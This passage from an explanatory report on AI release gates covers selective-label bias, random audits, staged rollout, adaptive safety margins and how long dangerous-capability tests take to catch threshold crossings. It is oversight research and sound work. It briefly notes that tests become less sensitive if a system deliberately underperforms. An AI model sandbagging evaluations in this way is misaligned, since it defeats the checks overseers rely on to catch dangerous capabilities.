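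*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes one remedy, reject inference, in which the analyst predicts the missing outcomes from released cases with the same recorded features. Here the analyst would assign the 40 held candidates a risk of 8 percent instead of 63. For decisions that also relied on unrecorded information, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) derives bounds instead of a single estimate. If the developer assumes nothing about the held candidates, they could all be acceptable or all unacceptable, so the risk at this score could be from 5 to 45 percent. To narrow that range, the developer has to assume a limit on how much riskier the held candidates are than the released ones.

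A company with several reviewers can sometimes learn more by comparing their decisions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) discusses methods that use differences in leniency, such as those between judges who receive bail cases almost at random. Suppose a strict team releases 60 percent of candidates, of which 4 percent are unacceptable, and a lenient team releases 70 percent, of which 6 percent are unacceptable. Out of every 100 candidates, the lenient team releases 10 more, including 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8 more unacceptable ones. So about 82 percent of the holds that only the strict team would make are false, meaning that the candidate is acceptable. This calculation requires that the company assign candidates to teams at random and that the lenient team release everything the strict team would. It also doesn't show how many of the 30 percent of candidates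 that both teams would hold are acceptable.

When a gate uses only a recorded score, the developer has a record of all the information behind each decision. But the gate releases every candidate above the threshold and none below it, so no released candidate has the same score as one that was held back.

### What tested changes cannot reveal

The same gap can occur above the threshold. Schultzberg's gate for a customer-support agent accepts changes that gain at least 2.94 points on the test and rejects changes with large losses. Once the gate is in use, only the changes in between go to an A/B test, so only they produce careful measurements of the outcome for users.

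If the outcome improves in a straight line with the gain on the test, as Schultzberg's model assumes, A/B tests in the middle region are enough to estimate the line and extend it. The line predicts an improvement of 0.24 points for a change that gains 2.5 points on the test, which A/B tests can check. It predicts 0.38 points for a change that gains 4, but the gate ships such changes without an A/B test.

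Schultzberg proves that no amount of data from the middle region can test the extension. Imagine that all the scores stay the same, as do the outcomes of changes that score below 2.94. Among changes that score above 2.94, any share from 0 to 100 percent could make the outcome 1 point worse while the rest make it 1 point better. The A/B test data would be the same for every share, because the A/B tests never include a change above 2.94. More tests would estimate the line in the middle more precisely, but they wouldn't narrow the possible range for the share of shipped changes that fail.

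This differs from the reviewer example, in which the log gave a wrong estimate of the risk. Schultzberg's gate selects on a score the team has recorded, so the estimate is right if the model is right, but the team cannot find out whether the model is right.

Retraining only on accepted cases can also mislead a developer. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which every accepted case turns out well, and fitting the model to those cases pushes it to the most extreme setting available.

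### Random audits

Schultzberg proposes running A/B tests on a random fraction of the changes that the gate would ship. The selection needs to be random because a team that audits the changes that worry it most will overestimate the failure rate, and a team that audits the ones that seem routine will probably underestimate it.

A team can audit the gate without delaying a release by shipping the change and keeping a small share of users on the old version for comparison. The smaller that group is, the more observations the team needs for the same precision.

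Counting apparent failures would be misleading because A/B tests are noisy. In the support example, with a standard error of 0.3 points, about 16 percent of audited changes would appear to make the outcome worse, though only 4.9 percent actually fail to improve it. Schultzberg instead compares each measured outcome with the model's prediction. Shipped changes should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, and a detector accumulates evidence that the audited changes are averaging less than that.

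He tested this in the simulation where, from the seventh period on, test gains beyond 2 points began to hurt users. The gate considered 150 changes per period. Without audits, it shipped about 19 of them, and from the seventh period on, about 6 of those 19 failed to improve the outcome.

| Monitoring | Runs that detected the fault | Runs with a false alarm before it | Failed changes shipped after it, per run |
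|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A/B tests of middle-scoring changes only | 1.7% | 4.7% | 59 |
| Audits of 40% of changes due to ship | 96% | 2.5% | 23 |

The audits typically took 3.5 periods, or roughly 27 audited changes, to detect the fault. The team then went back to testing every change. Schultzberg also tried using the audits to refit the gate instead of shutting it down. This reduced failed changes from 59 to 31 per run but raised their share among shipped changes to 36 percent. The share probably rose because the refitted gate still used a straight-line model. Raising the threshold would then select the changes with the largest test gains, which had become the most harmful.

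The audit rate mostly determines how long detection takes. A rate of 40 percent produces about 8 audits per period, and a rate of 10 percent produces about 2. If detection still took 27 audits, it would take about 14 periods at the lower rate, and 6 failed changes would ship in most of those periods. A smaller fault would take longer to find at either rate.

Schultzberg does not settle which audit rate is best. He notes that a team that ships many changes can audit a small fraction of them, while a team that ships few has to audit a large fraction and saves few experiments by having a gate. Because he refitted the model in every period, the detector's nominal 5 percent limit on false alarms is only a rule of thumb, although the false alarm rate in his simulations stayed below it.

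For rare failures, the number of audits matters more than the method. Suppose that 5 percent of releases are unacceptable and that an audit always identifies them. The probability that 60 random audits miss them all is

0.95^60 = 4.6 percent.

If 1 percent of releases are unacceptable, 60 audits have a 55 percent chance of finding none of them, so a clean record is weak evidence against failures that rare. A team that ships 100 changes a year and audits one in ten would take six years to complete 60 audits. A company that releases a few major models a year has no reason to sample and should measure the outcomes of every release.

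### Checking the holds

Random audits can also include held candidates when releasing one by mistake would do little harm. A team could send a rejected style of support reply to a few hundred customers and see whether it really does worse. But randomly releasing a candidate suspected of serious harm is not acceptable, because learning the false-hold rate is not worth the risk. If a gate holds 20 candidates and 5 of them could help someone build a weapon, releasing 2 at random has a 45 percent chance of including at least one of the 5.

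A restricted trial can sometimes show safely what would have happened if a refused change had been made. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for software that controls mobile phone networks. On an isolated radio link, the researchers required a download speed of at least 30 megabits per second and proposed larger and larger reductions in signal strength. The gate approved reductions of up to 30 decibels and refused 35 and 40. The researchers then bypassed the gate and made both refused changes. The speed fell below the minimum at 40 decibels, so that refusal was correct, but it stayed just above the minimum at 35, so that refusal was a false hold.

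An AI developer can do something similar by running a held agent in shadow mode, where nobody acts on its output, but this does not show how people would use or misuse the agent.

The developer can also draw a random sample of holds and have experts evaluate each held model for longer, to estimate how many holds they would reverse. If the experts rely on the same flawed benchmark as the gate, they may confirm the gate's mistakes. Sampling does not help with a single important hold, such as OpenAI's on GPT-6.1 Astra, where the developer can only examine that model more closely.

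Later evidence sometimes shows whether blocking a system was the right decision. A competitor may release a similar system, or the developer may release a repaired version and learn which fears were justified. Neither comparison is exact, because the released system has different safeguards and possibly different users.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives a candidate to a small share of users and expands access if nothing goes wrong. In the kind of audit Schultzberg proposes, most users get the new version at once and a small group keeps the old one. Both allow a fair comparison if the developer assigns users at random. Giving selected partners early access does not allow a fair comparison, because they may be unusually careful or skilled.

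Staged release limits the harm from every false release, whereas an audit limits harm only once the developer acts on it. This matters because, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), people often discover unexpected capabilities only after deployment, and current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

A small first stage is also less likely to reveal a rare failure. Suppose a product handles 10 million conversations a day and a new version fails dangerously in one conversation per million. A week at 1 percent of traffic covers 700,000 conversations. The expected number of dangerous failures that week is 0.7, compared with 70 at full traffic, but the developer has only about a 50 percent chance of seeing even one before expanding access.

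The decision to expand a staged release is another gate, with its own threshold and errors. A developer who stops at the first complaint will hold back many good versions, while waiting for statistical proof will expose more users to bad ones. Staged release also gives little protection when one user is enough to cause a disaster, or when harm appears only after months of use. It provides no information about candidates that never reached the first stage.

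### Thresholds that learn from errors

A developer can also let a gate adjust itself after each observed error. The software that Zhang and colleagues studied proposes actions such as switching off an idle network cell to save energy. A simulation kept in sync with the live network predicts the result, and the gate puts a margin around that prediction. The gate approves the action only if every outcome within the margin is safe.

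After each decision, the gate compares the prediction with what happened and updates the margin *q*:

new *q* = max{0, *q* + *γ* × (miss − *α*)}.

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, *α* is the target miss rate, and *γ* is the step size. With *α* at 10 percent and *γ* at 0.05 points, a miss widens the margin by 0.045 points and a correct prediction narrows it by 0.005. Nine correct predictions cancel one miss, so the margin stops drifting when about one prediction in ten misses. If the gate blocks an action, the network carries on unchanged, and the gate scores its prediction for the unchanged network instead.

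Zhang and colleagues prove that over *T* decisions the average miss rate is at most

*α* + (*B* + *γ*)/(*γT*),

where *B* is the largest error the gate can record. The result holds however the network changes. It also limits unsafe approvals. The gate approves an action only when the whole margin is safe, so an unsafe result must lie outside the margin and count as a miss.

The guarantee becomes useful only after many decisions. If *B* is 20 points and *γ* is 0.05, the second term is 401/*T*, which falls to 1 percentage point after 40,100 decisions. A network controller that decides once a second would make that many in about 11 hours, but a company that releases ten AI systems a year would need about four thousand years.

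In the simulated tests with drifting conditions, the margin contained the outcome about 84 percent of the time instead of the intended 90. The tests lasted only 27 to 35 decisions, so the margin could grow by at most 1.75 points when it needed to grow by 3.5 to 9.6. This caused few unsafe approvals, because the gate had already refused the proposed action in at least 70 percent of the decisions where the prediction missed. In longer runs with a 5 percent limit, unsafe approvals made up 0.16 percent of decisions in the worst drift scenario.

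The limit caps unsafe approvals as a share of all decisions, not as a share of approvals. A gate that approves only one action in ten could therefore meet a 10 percent limit even if every action it approved were unsafe. With the limit at 30 percent, 92.3 percent of the actions that Zhang and colleagues' gate approved were safe, but it approved only 47 percent of the actions that would have been safe.

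An average also ignores how bad each error is. The margin widens by 0.045 points whether an outcome falls 0.1 points or 15 points outside it, and the gate adjusts only after the error has happened. This is reasonable for an action that slows down some phones until the next decision reverses it. It would not protect against an AI system whose first serious failure is irreversible, even if the gate then met its guaranteed average over the long run.

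### Drift between model generations

Tests can become outdated when a new generation of models has abilities that the tests barely cover. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how long it could take to notice that AI systems have crossed a danger threshold.

They assume that danger lies on a single scale, that each test targets one level of it, and that a system can pass tests only up to its true level, so there are no false alarms. The evaluator's estimate of danger is the highest level at which the system passes a test. If the tests have a constant sensitivity *r*, the probability that they fail to show that a system at level *y* has crossed a threshold *y*\* is

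exp(−*r* × (*y* − *y*\*)).

For a system two levels past the threshold, this is 37 percent when *r* is 0.5 and 2 percent when *r* is 2.

In their illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one level per time step. Their results match sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, and the table gives the exact chances of a miss for those values. The last two rows show what happens if sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests.

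| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag when detected, in time steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 throughout | under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 |

The average lag can be misleading on its own because it leaves out crossings that nobody detects. This is why it is shorter in the last row than in the second, even though the tests in the last row are worse. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold above the level where sensitivity drops, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80 percent, while the average lag stayed around one step.

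A sudden jump in ability makes weak tests more dangerous. Suppose a developer's last model was at level 4 and the next is at level 7. With the tests in the last row, a gate meant to hold every model above level 5 would release the new model 55 percent of the time. With a sensitivity of 2 throughout, the gate would release it 2 percent of the time.

Bova and colleagues chose the numbers behind these lags for illustration, and a time step does not correspond to any number of months, so the lags are not forecasts. They considered published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another organization that tests AI models, but concluded that inferring real sensitivities from them was too difficult for now. Real tests also produce false alarms, and they would be less sensitive if a system deliberately underperformed. The model is more useful for planning, where it supports dividing a testing budget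 between the level that current systems seem to have reached and the more dangerous levels above it.

The testing schedule adds more delay. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that developers cannot run dangerous-capability evaluations constantly. If a developer tests every six months and a crossing is equally likely at any time, the next test will come an average of three months after the crossing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a developer's commitment to evaluate again when a model shows meaningful new capabilities, because by the time anyone notices a jump, it may be larger than the developer's safeguards can handle. The paper recommends testing at regular intervals.

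Developers can compensate for some of the delay by setting an early-warning level below the danger threshold. In Bova and colleagues' model, if danger rises gradually and the warning level is one step below the threshold, tests with a sensitivity of 2 give a warning before danger reaches the threshold 86 percent of the time, and tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 do so 39 percent of the time. With the warning level two steps below, the figures rise to 98 and 63 percent. This margin is a guard band and, like other guard bands, it leads to more false holds.
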